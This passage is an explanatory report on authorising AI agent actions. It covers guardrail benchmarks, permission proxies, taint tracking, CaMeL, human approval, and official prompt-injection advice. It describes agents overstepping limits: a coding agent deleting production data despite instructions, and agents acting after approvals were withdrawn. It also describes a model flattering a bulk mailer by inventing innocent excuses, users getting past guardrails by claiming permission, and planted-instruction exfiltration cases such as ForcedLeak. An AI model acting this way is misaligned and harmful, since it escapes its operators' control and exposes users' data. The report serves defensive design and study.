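| Nemotron | 76 | 58 | 12 |
| PolicyGuard | 46 | 47 | 67 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 72 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard, a content-safety filter, was right on 88 of the 160 requests (55%). This score doesn't indicate a defect in the product, which sorts text by a fixed list of harms. Jing and colleagues included it to show how such a filter does on a question it was not built for. It blocked requests in five scenarios, three of which involve using material for a different purpose, such as marketing instead of an audit. The forbidden versions of those three may read like privacy violations.

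The two perfect scores belong to Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, a downloadable OpenAI guardrail that applies the customer's own policy. Both generate written reasoning before they answer, averaging about 1,350 and 300 tokens per request respectively, which makes them vulnerable to text that prolongs a review. Zero errors on 80 forbidden requests is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 4%, by the calculation used earlier for false alarms. The actual uncertainty is larger because the requests come in related groups.

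A guardrail that accepts a custom policy may not be able to apply it. PolicyGuard allowed 46 permitted requests and 47 forbidden ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. The test itself may partly explain this result, because Jing and colleagues had to adapt PolicyGuard to judge an operation before it happened.

### 1,215 requests with an engine's answer

For the second part of the benchmark, Jing and colleagues collected public examples for two policy engines, OpenFGA and Cedar, and used each engine's answer as the correct label. A policy engine is a program that reads rules and facts in a formal notation and calculates whether the rules allow a request. The test set has 767 allowed and 448 forbidden requests. The models received the rules, the request and the current facts, but not the answer.

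Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of the requests correctly, wrongly approving one and wrongly denying ten. Like Qwen3.5-27B, Safeguard was perfect on the prose scenarios, but it judged only 84.2% of these requests correctly, mainly because it denied 174 of the 767 lawful ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B judged 69.4% correctly and approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

The one wrong approval let Bob view a root folder. He owned a document inside it, but under the rules, owning a document gives no access to the folder above it. Safeguard also wrongly refused Diana's request to view an expense claim she had submitted. The rules treat a submitter as an editor and an editor as a viewer, so she had access, but establishing this took two steps.

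The two requests in each of 24 pairs shared the same rules and question and differed only in their facts, which made one lawful and the other forbidden. Qwen3.5-27B got both right in 23 pairs, Safeguard in 20 and Qwen3.5-9B in 4.

These results come from public example files, which the models may have seen in training, as Young suspected of his own public prompts. A company should test a model on its own rules before relying on the 99.1% figure. Even if that figure holds, a model handling 100,000 requests a day, 1% of them forbidden, would wrongly approve about two and wrongly deny about 1,300. The estimate of two wrong approvals is very rough because it is based on Bob's folder alone.

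### Blocks that were not denials

The benchmark starts an operation only if the guardrail clearly answers "allow", so an unreadable answer blocks it. This rule, called failing closed, is sensible for refunds, but it makes a broken guardrail look excellent, because one that gives only unreadable answers lets no unauthorised operation through.

Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed review in JSON, a strict data format, giving a finding and supporting evidence for each requirement of the policy. In the first run, none of the 80 forbidden requests went through, but the model correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 were stopped only because the program could not read the model's answer, almost always due to a syntax error. The same errors stopped most of the 80 lawful requests, and only ten went through. In three further runs, between 117 and 124 of the 160 reviews were unusable.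 The larger Qwen3.5-27B, run without written reasoning, failed on 48 to 50.

The malware scanner that passes refused files has the same fault in reverse. Operators who track only how many forbidden actions went through would not notice the fault, so they have to count unusable reviews separately.

The problem was easy to fix with software that restricts the model, at each step, to tokens that keep the output in the required format. This restriction gives the model no information about permissions. With it, every review was usable, and in the first set-up the number of lawful requests allowed rose from 10 to 71, still with no forbidden requests allowed.

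The repaired review did change which requests got through. When Jing and colleagues had simply asked Qwen3.5-9B for a one-word decision, it allowed 60 lawful requests. With the repaired review, it allowed 13 that it had previously blocked and blocked two that it had previously allowed, including Leah's $75 refund. The net gain of 11 would not help a shop that issues such refunds all day. Jing and colleagues recommend listing the lawful requests that must keep working and checking them after every change to the guardrail, without letting gains elsewhere make up for a loss on the list.

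Answers also varied between runs with the same setup. Most chat products allow some randomness in the model's output, and with this setting Qwen3.5-9B approved 3, 0 and 14 of the 80 forbidden requests in three runs of the simple question.

### A second reviewer that vetoed 171 lawful requests

Companies often respond to an unreliable check by adding another. Jing and colleagues used their existing verdicts on the 1,215 engine-labelled requests to calculate what would happen if several models all had to approve a request.

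| Models that must approve | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

A second reviewer can only remove approvals, whether they are right or wrong. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed the approval of Bob's folder request, but also 171 lawful approvals. Safeguard wrongly denied 166 of these and ran out of tokens on the other five. Adding the weak Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.5-27B removed 109 lawful approvals and no wrong ones. A company that already uses Qwen3.5-9B would gain from adding Qwen3.5-27B, which removes 260 wrong approvals and eight lawful ones, but it would do better to use Qwen3.5-27B alone.

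Whether Safeguard's veto is worth having depends on how common forbidden requests are. Let *b* be their share of all requests, and let a wrong approval do *r* times the damage of a wrongful denial. The veto prevents one wrong approval per 448 forbidden requests and causes 171 denials per 767 lawful ones, so it pays only if

*b* × *r* / 448 > (1 − *b*) × 171 / 767

At *b* = 1%, *r* has to exceed about 9,900. Small refunds fall far short of that, though irreversibly deleting a hospital's records might come close. The formula also leaves out how users react to denials. Jing and colleagues warn that users who meet too many of them may give the agent broader permissions or switch the guardrail off.

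### Where an engine already has the answer

Qwen3.5-27B's results are good evidence that a capable model can apply a stated policy to stated facts, but they are a weak argument for using one where an authorisation engine exists. The engine is correct by definition on all 1,215 requests, so a model can at best match it, and Qwen3.5-27B wrote about 2,900 tokens per decision to come close. A company that keeps its permissions in OpenFGA or Cedar should use that engine for authorisation decisions.

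The case for using models is stronger where permissions exist only in prose. In one scenario a clinician accepts a patient's handover at 18:55, the transfer takes effect at 19:00, and the clinician updates the care plan at 19:05. The update is authorised, but an engine can confirm that only after somebody has extracted the three times and a rule from the messages. Jing and colleagues encoded all 50 scenarios formally, and two separately written programs reproduced 198 of the 200 labels. The programs could not decide the other two because an approval did not restate its issuer's authority, which the human labellers had inferred from context. But the encoding needed more than 3,000 facts from the text, and few companies will do that much work for every email.

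*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model uses facts that tools have confirmed to decide whether the policy's conditions for an action are met, and the surrounding program blocks the action until the model authorises it. This prevents the agent from skipping the review, although the model can still make the wrong decision.

Facts can also go out of date while an agent works. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave agents tasks in which somebody withdrew an approval, or changed a condition it depended on, before the agent had finished. The agents were instructed to make a change only while the approval still held. Without a notice that something had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the numbers fell to one and zero, so the models followed the rule when they had the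 facts. In some runs their tools could have revealed the change, but they often went ahead anyway. A check inside the service when the change was written stopped every unauthorised change, which is guaranteed if the check applies the same rule, and typically added less than a millisecond.

### Claimed and verified permission

The benchmark also contains only true evidence. Neither part includes a forged delegation, a requester who lies or an instruction planted to mislead the reviewer. Qwen3.5-27B's 160 correct verdicts therefore don't show how it would treat the false documents an attacker would supply.

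Attackers often don't need a document. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, analyses prompt logs from people who used tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini for hacking, fraud and spam. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The users mostly got past guardrails just by saying that they owned the equipment or had permission, and Talos found no sophisticated tricks. One fraudster saved the claim in the assistant's memory, so that it applied to every later session.

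In the clearest case, a bulk mailer planned to send account notices to millions of old addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with his site and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When he replied that they were former users, the model withdrew the objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

Other models refused. One would not test a company's systems without a link to a bug bounty programme or a written scope, and another would not run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Cisco Talos gives no success rate, so "mostly" is the researchers' impression of the logs they could find. Attackers who gave up at the first refusal would have left little in the logs, so the models probably look more compliant than they are. Some of the people claiming permission may also have had it, since Talos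 admits it could not always tell.

These logs are consistent with the benchmark, because Jing and colleagues tested whether a model draws the right conclusion from evidence, whereas the models in the logs had to decide whether to believe the evidence. A claimed permission is a statement by someone who wants the action done. It becomes verified when a program checks it against a record that this person cannot edit.

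*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how labelling a claim of authorisation as unverified affects models that review agents' actions. Hu wrote 40 requests that would be fine with real authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each came with a note that the action was authorised. When the note said that this was another agent's unverified assertion, Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% of the requests. Without that warning it approved 98%, almost exactly as many as when the note began with the word "verified". DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved 6% with the warning and over 98% without it. Mistral-7B approved everything even with the warning.

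Agents lose such warnings even without an attacker. Hu had five models shorten notes for an agent's memory, and they dropped the meaning of the warning in 36% to 90% of cases. Telling the reviewers to reject unverified claims solved the problem for Qwen2.5-14B but made Llama-3.1-8B turn down many legitimate requests. Most of these models are small or old, so current models might do better.

Instructions do help in some settings. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested models that screen job applicants, and had an unauthorised user ask them to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. The models complied 65% of the time when nothing in the prompt showed where the request came from. Adding a rule about which roles may change the criteria cut this to 6%. That is a big improvement, but unauthorised requests would still succeed often enough for someone in a hiring department to notice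 the weakness. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) found that chat models can correctly say they have no way to verify a user's claim to be their developer, and later accept the claim based on a test that they wrote and marked themselves.

AuthorizationPairs would be a stronger test if it included people who lie. *FraudBench* (2026) does this for banking. A simulated caller manipulates identity and authorisation over a whole conversation, while an agent with 17 privileged tools tries to follow the bank's policies.

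Leah's refund is easy to verify. The shop has a record of delegations, the login establishes who is asking, and code can compare the two without using a model. A public chatbot's provider has no such record when a stranger says that a server is his. It can vet the customer beforehand, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do for security work, or have the model ask for evidence that can be checked, such as the bug bounty link. The link would show which systems the programme lets people test, but the stranger could still go beyond those limits once the model had agreed to help.

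## A permission proxy and other checks outside the model

A company can write an agent's permissions into its prompt and rely on the model to obey them, instead of checking them in code. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted production data although its instructions clearly forbade any changes. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how often such instructions fail and built a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, to enforce the permissions instead.

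### From a signed token to a list of tools

The proxy works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call the tools a server offers. MCP itself has no way to limit an agent to the tools that suit its role, so the proxy adds one.

1. The agent presents a signed token that states its role, such as "analytics". The proxy verifies the signature, so nothing the model writes can change the role.
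2. A registry gives each tool one or more attributes, such as "payments" or "messaging".
3. A policy file lists the attributes that each role may use.
4. When the agent asks which tools exist, the proxy returns only those with a permitted attribute. The model never receives the names of the others.
5. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the tool's attributes again before passing on the call.

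The second check is necessary because a model can name a tool that wasn't on its list, by guessing or because a planted instruction supplied the name. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that hiding a tool is not enough if the agent can still call it.

### Requests that fit a forbidden tool

Uppala assembled 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub. He wrote 200 requests for which the most suitable tool was one the agent had no permission to use. Some requests named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some claimed special authority, and the rest began with something harmless. The table gives the share of requests for which each model chose a forbidden tool.

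| Model | All tools shown, no instructions | All tools shown, prompt forbids some | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

When nobody had told the models that any tool was off limits, they chose forbidden tools in 48% to 68% of cases. The abstract wrongly says they did so "even when explicitly instructed not to". The middle column shows the results of the test of prompting, in which the prompt named every permitted tool and forbade all others. The models still broke the rule between 4% and 37% of the time. Haiku did worst on requests that claimed authority, choosing a forbidden tool for 22% of them.

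These rates probably overstate the problem, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time. In a further test, he let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the prompt to restrain it, Haiku made no call on 99 of them. But it also completed fewer than 20% of 140 legitimate requests, so it may have been reluctant to call any tool in this set-up. All three models are small and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt, so a stronger model with a better prompt might well beat 4%.

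The proxy restricted the models but did not improve their decisions about when to call a tool. Llama still called a tool for 71 of the 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy.

### Why the proxy scored zero

The two guardrails with perfect scores on AuthorizationPairs may still have a small error rate, but the proxy's rule guarantees its result of zero violations. The proxy passes a call only if the tool has at least one attribute that the agent's role permits, and the test counted a violation only when a model chose a tool from outside its permitted domain. The proxy blocks every such call, whatever the model or prompt, so a test of 2,000 requests instead of 200 would also have found no violations.

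The zero depends on assumptions, most of which Uppala states. The token issuer must be trustworthy, because anyone who steals its signing key can assign themselves any role. The registry must be intact, because an attacker who can edit it could relabel a payments tool as an analytics tool or add a malicious tool. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that passes its task to a second agent with broader permissions. The tools must also be reachable only through the proxy.

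The proxy's rule is still coarse. A tool labelled both "analytics" and "payments" is available to agents with either permission. The rule also covers only which tools an agent calls, not how it uses them, so an agent that may issue refunds can issue the wrong one.

The proxy typically took only 1.5 milliseconds per request on a single machine, though Uppala did not test it under heavy load. Listing 500 tools in a prompt instead would use about 25,000 tokens on every request.

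Bhattarai and Vu state the same kind of guarantee as a theorem about their checker, which they call a command gate. The gate has a finite set of action types and gives a verdict on each action based on the action itself, its parameters (such as a recipient or an amount) and its context. If the gate's verdicts are correct, deterministic and made without a language model, and no action can bypass the gate, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside the set or that the gate denies.

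The proof is short because the conditions almost state the conclusion. In practice, engineers can use the conditions as a list of properties to verify, all of them in ordinary code. The model still picks *a* and *p*, so a planted instruction can influence which of the actions allowed by σ it chooses.

### The same planted instruction in two sessions

Suppose the accounts clerk asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message contains a planted instruction to forward the company's salary file to an outside address. Summarising requires only reading, so the company gives this session a read-only token. The model may try to follow the planted instruction, but the proxy offers it no tool for sending mail and rejects any attempt to call one.

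In the afternoon the clerk asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice, so this session must be able to send mail outside the company. If the assistant reads the same planted instruction now, the check receives the clerk's identity, the action "send mail" and an outside address, and allows the request. A rule restricting mail to colleagues would block both the theft and the reply to the supplier.

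To tell the two messages apart, the check needs information about what they contain and where the address came from. **Data-flow tracking** provides this by attaching labels to data that stay with it as it moves. Bhattarai and Vu rank their labels from untrusted to internal to confidential. Data may not flow to a destination with a lower label unless someone explicitly declassifies it, which leaves a record. The salary file is confidential and the outside address is untrusted, so the check blocks that message and allows the reply about the invoice.

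Labels can also record where data came from. In **taint tracking**, data from an untrusted source is labelled as tainted, and so is anything computed from it. A rule might then require the recipient's address to come from the clerk or the company's list of suppliers, and never from the text of an email.

Anything a language model has read can affect what it writes, so a strict tracker has to treat every sentence the model writes after opening an outside email as tainted, including the reply that the clerk asked for. Bhattarai and Vu list this over-tainting among the risks of their design and rely on declassification to recover the lost usefulness.

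CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, reduces the problem by basing the plan only on the user's request. For the afternoon task, the plan might be to find the supplier's question, look up the invoice and reply to the supplier. The email can supply details for those steps but can't add a step that forwards a file. When a step calls a tool, code checks whether the data may be used that way.

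*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, while an undefended agent solved 84%. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 agent tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, with 629 tests of whether planted text can hijack the agent.

In *ActGov*, a rival team (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL with four models and found a much larger drop in task completion than the original result showed. The adapted version completed 18% to 31% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while undefended agents completed 65% to 88%. It reduced the rate of successful attacks from a range of 3% to 7% to at most 0.2%. The adaptation and the choice of models may account for much of the gap with the original result.

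On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, the adapted CaMeL completed no tasks. A poor result is plausible, though a score of zero is harder to believe. AgentDyn's tasks often require the agent to learn what to do next from a document or website, and a plan made before reading anything can't easily allow for that.

### Keeping data out of the model's reach

Never giving the model the salary file would also make the afternoon session safer. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda describe a boundary that checks each outgoing call and removes from the response any records and fields that the agent's job does not require. The data owner sets the maximum access, which the agent's builder can narrow but not widen.

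They tested it on simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow, in 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data reached the model or appeared exactly in its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. The failure rate fell from 57.6% for agents restrained only by prompts to 0.2% with the boundary. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% compared with 79.1%. Some of the lost requests had been fulfilled only by exposing protected data, and the share completed both safely and usefully rose by about 22 percentage points. Redpanda has a production version of this system, so it has an interest in these results.

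Removing a value does not always keep it secret. In four final answers, the agents worked out a protected value exactly, although it had never entered their context. In a separate trial, the number of records left after filtering revealed information.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a similar limit in a system for sharing data between companies. The contents of protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when a prompt asked it to respect those fields, and in none when code applied the restriction. But sensitive values got through in all seven tests where they appeared outside the named fields. A rule that removes the "salary" column doesn't remove a salary mentioned in the "comments" column.

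### What Aljumaily and colleagues measured

Aljumaily and colleagues compared guardrails with checks in code on 13 small tasks, using two small Qwen models. Each combination of model and defence was tested on 156 attacks and 78 harmless runs. The simplest check in code, an allow-list, restricts which tools the agent may call, as Uppala's proxy does. Argument checks also examine the details of each call, such as the recipient. Task-bound permissions allow only the calls the task needs and restrict where confidential data can go. Among the guardrails, "spotlighting" marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and the detector is the same model asked to spot attacks.

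| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (1.5B / 7B model) | Harmless tasks completed (1.5B / 7B model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Careful argument checks | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% |
| Task-bound permissions, spotlighting and detector | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

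The allow-list did poorly because most of the attacks misused a tool that the agent was permitted to call. This is a reason not to read Uppala's zero as a general measure of safety. Task-bound permissions did much better, partly because the scoring used the same list of authorised actions as the permissions.

All 14 attacks that got past the task-bound permissions involved the same task. The agent had permission to write a report on a pressure reading, and the planted text made it write a false one. The larger model did so in all 12 of its attempts. The detector stack stopped these attacks on the larger model, which the permissions could not do. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and with the smaller model the same stack let 10% through and reduced the number of harmless tasks completed.

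The smaller model completed more harmless tasks with task-bound permissions than without them. It often made unauthorised calls unprompted, and the permissions blocked these.

The paper's results on persistent attackers, human approval and taint tracking come from a simulation. In it, an attacker with up to 25 attempts defeats every set of guardrails 100% of the time but gets past the task-bound permissions in 8% of campaigns. The 100% figure follows from the researchers' assumption that guardrails weaken with every attempt. Using rates measured on real models, they calculated that an attacker repeating the best fixed attack ten times would beat the detector stack 38% of the time on the smaller model and 0% of the time on the larger. They acknowledge that this contradicts their assumption. An attacker who adapted to the detector would probably do better than either figure, but the researchers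 did not test this.

### Permitted actions and mistaken permissions

The false pressure report illustrates the most serious objection to permission checks, which is that they don't prevent harmful uses of permitted actions. An article published by O'Reilly gives a sample policy that lets an agent approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered suppliers, with a person's consent required above $10,000. The policy would stop a fraudulent invoice for $1.2 million, but it would pass repeated fraudulent invoices for $9,000 from a registered supplier. Lee and Lee say that combining permitted steps to produce a forbidden result is probably the most important threat their own design leaves open.

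A daily limit on the total approved would cap the loss, so more precise rules are part of the answer. But some rules can't be made precise. Baracaldo distinguishes strict policies, such as who may open a database, from fuzzy ones, such as a ban on hateful speech. She thinks it is reasonable to enforce fuzzy policies with a model, since nothing better exists, but a mistake to enforce strict ones that way. Permission checks also don't help when the harm is in the text of the answer, as with the weapons instructions that Anthropic's classifiers block.

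A permission can also be wrong. In September 2025 researchers at Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce agents. According to the O'Reilly article, an attacker could plant instructions in an online sales enquiry. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, it would send customer data to an outside server. Salesforce's rules permitted the destination because its domain was on a list of trusted domains, but the domain's registration had expired and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. The check worked as written, so the remedy was to correct the list.

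The enforcing code can have flaws too. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 variants of attacks, many of which disguised a forbidden address, file path or value by writing it differently. Simple argument checks would have admitted 18 of them, careful argument checks six, and task-bound permissions one. The two sets of argument checks had performed about equally against the fixed attacks in the table, so ordinary testing might not have shown that the careful checks were better.

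Permissions are also harder to set for general-purpose agents. A company can easily decide what a summarising tool needs, but it cannot predict what an employee will ask of a coding agent that also queries company data. If it grants more permissions in advance to avoid interruptions, the check protects less. The O'Reilly article recommends granting each permission only for the action that needs it and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. Somebody must still write the rules the gate uses to grant or refuse those requests.

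### Asking a person

Companies often have a person make the decisions that code can't. But reviewers get tired, and an attacker can keep submitting requests. If a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests and each decision is independent, an attacker who submits 22 harmful requests has a 90% chance of getting at least one approved.

The simulated reviewer in the study by Aljumaily and colleagues starts at that error rate and makes more errors as requests accumulate. When the reviewer was the only check, a fully compromised model obtained approval for a severe action in every run. Requiring approval for severe actions gave no further protection when permissions were bound to the task, because the permissions had already blocked those actions.

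Review did help when it covered minor actions taken after the agent had read outside text. It cut a compromised model's success rate from 23% to 9%, but it required more than one approval request for every two harmless tasks. These percentages are for an invented reviewer, and real reviewers may approve everything by habit. The advice to ask people only about what code can't decide, such as whether a report is true, seems sound.

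Limiting the number of approval requests also helps against fatigue. In the simulation without permission checks, allowing one approval request per task and automatically denying the rest reduced severe actions from 100% to 17%. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

### Policies drafted by a model

Precise rules take a lot of work to write, and every new tool needs more of them. ActGov, a system by Zhang and colleagues at the Southern University of Science and Technology in China, uses a language model to do much of this work.

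1. The model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, records of harmless tasks and examples of attacks that succeeded.
2. A solver, a program that does logical proofs, looks for any case in which the rules would permit something that a stated safety requirement forbids.
3. If the solver finds such a case, the model revises the rules. If it finds none, an administrator reviews them.
4. ActGov then freezes the rules, and ordinary code applies them to every action.

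The solver proves only that the rules meet the stated requirements, so it cannot detect a requirement that nobody wrote down. While the agent is running, a model still supplies some of the facts that the rules need, such as whether an address came from an untrusted source. If the model gets a fact wrong, the code will apply the rule correctly but to false information.

The table shows results on AgentDyn with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent. For the automatically drafted rules, the researchers left out the administrator's review and used less training material.

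| Rules | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| ActGov, reviewed by people | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| ActGov, drafted automatically | 0.7% | 53.3% |
| ActGov, with rules made for AgentDojo | 0% | 10.0% |

The rules made for another benchmark had the best security score but made the agent nearly useless. When weaker models drafted the rules automatically, attacks still succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the agent completed only about 30% of ordinary tasks. A low attack success rate is therefore no evidence that a model has drafted good rules. A company adopting such a system will probably need to supply many examples of its own legitimate work.

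Lee and Lee object to letting agents write rules that will bind agents, because an attacker could influence the draft. For example, an agent drafting rules for a database reads the column names, and one of those could contain a planted instruction. They would let agents draft rules but allow only a person to put them into force, which is broadly what ActGov does when administrators review its rules.

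They also show how much a reviewer can miss. They made 90 small changes to a data-sharing agreement, 75 of which altered what it permitted or required. Six of these changed only how a field was classified, for example from protected to unprotected, and left the policy text untouched. A filter meant to send risky changes to a person flagged none of these six. On a literal reading of its conditions, it also missed 33 of the other 69. ActGov's solver might miss such a reclassification too, if the rules and the safety requirements both relied on the altered label. Reviewers therefore need to approve changes to labels as well as rules.

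### Can planted data make a check refuse honest work?

A plain permission check is unaffected by the planted texts that make content guardrails block harmless requests. The clerk's assistant still has permission to read her mailbox, whatever an email contains. In Uppala's tests, the proxy denied none of the authorised calls that the models attempted.

Checks that track data are more exposed, because they become stricter when outside text arrives. One of Bhattarai and Vu's example rules denies access to confidential material if the agent has just read something untrusted, unless the user confirms. An attacker could trigger that rule by sending the clerk an email, even one that contains no attack.

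None of the studies cited here was designed to measure this kind of denial of service, and Aljumaily and colleagues explicitly exclude it, but the ActGov results give some indication of its effect. On AgentDyn, planted attacks reduced the share of users' tasks that undefended agents completed by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. With ActGov, the drop was 7 to 9 points. It is unclear from these figures whether ActGov denied the users' own actions or the agents spent their effort attempting the attackers' forbidden ones, but either way the users' tasks went unfinished. These attacks were meant to hijack the agent, and an attacker who only wanted to obstruct it might do more damage.

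Requiring human approval also lets an attacker obstruct work by flooding the approval queue. Lee and Lee list this among the threats to their design and respond with a quota for each participant. The quota limits the damage to the participant whose agent is causing the flood, but that participant may be the victim. If the clerk's assistant may ask for approval only once per task and a planted instruction uses up that request, the clerk's own request is automatically denied.

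An operator can limit the harm by splitting the work between two components. In Bhattarai and Vu's proposal, one with few privileges reads outside documents, and one with more privileges receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields. The clerk's assistant could then read a suspicious email in one session without making everything in her other sessions suspect. This is somewhat less convenient, because the privileged component can't consult the original document when the summary is poor.

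### Official advice on filters and permissions

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection. It advised designers to focus on safeguards that contain no language model and restrict what the system can do, rather than just trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

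Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC also says a model should have no more privileges than the party it interacts with. If this covers the sender of an email, the clerk's assistant should lose access to the salary file while it reads a stranger's message. That would defeat the planted instruction, but a stranger could also interrupt the assistant's work by sending a message.

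Microsoft sells a filter for prompt injection but puts more weight on using several layers of defence than on the filter alone. Microsoft (2025) describes its own defences as a combination of prevention, detection and limiting the damage. Detection relies on Prompt Shields, the product that Hackett and colleagues evaded. To limit damage, Microsoft asks users for consent and blocks known methods of stealing data with deterministic code. In separate guidance, Microsoft tells developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to combine probabilistic with deterministic defences. It recommends giving agents few privileges, removing each privilege after use, and having a person confirm risky actions as the last line of defence.

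OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency and Google's advice to Android developers agree with the NCSC that the systems the model calls should decide what is permitted. None of the four bodies recommends giving up filters. They differ mainly in emphasis, and a company with a limited budget would follow the NCSC by restricting dangerous actions first.

The NCSC also says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. For example, the clerk's company might reasonably let the assistant draft replies to suppliers but use ordinary software for the payroll.
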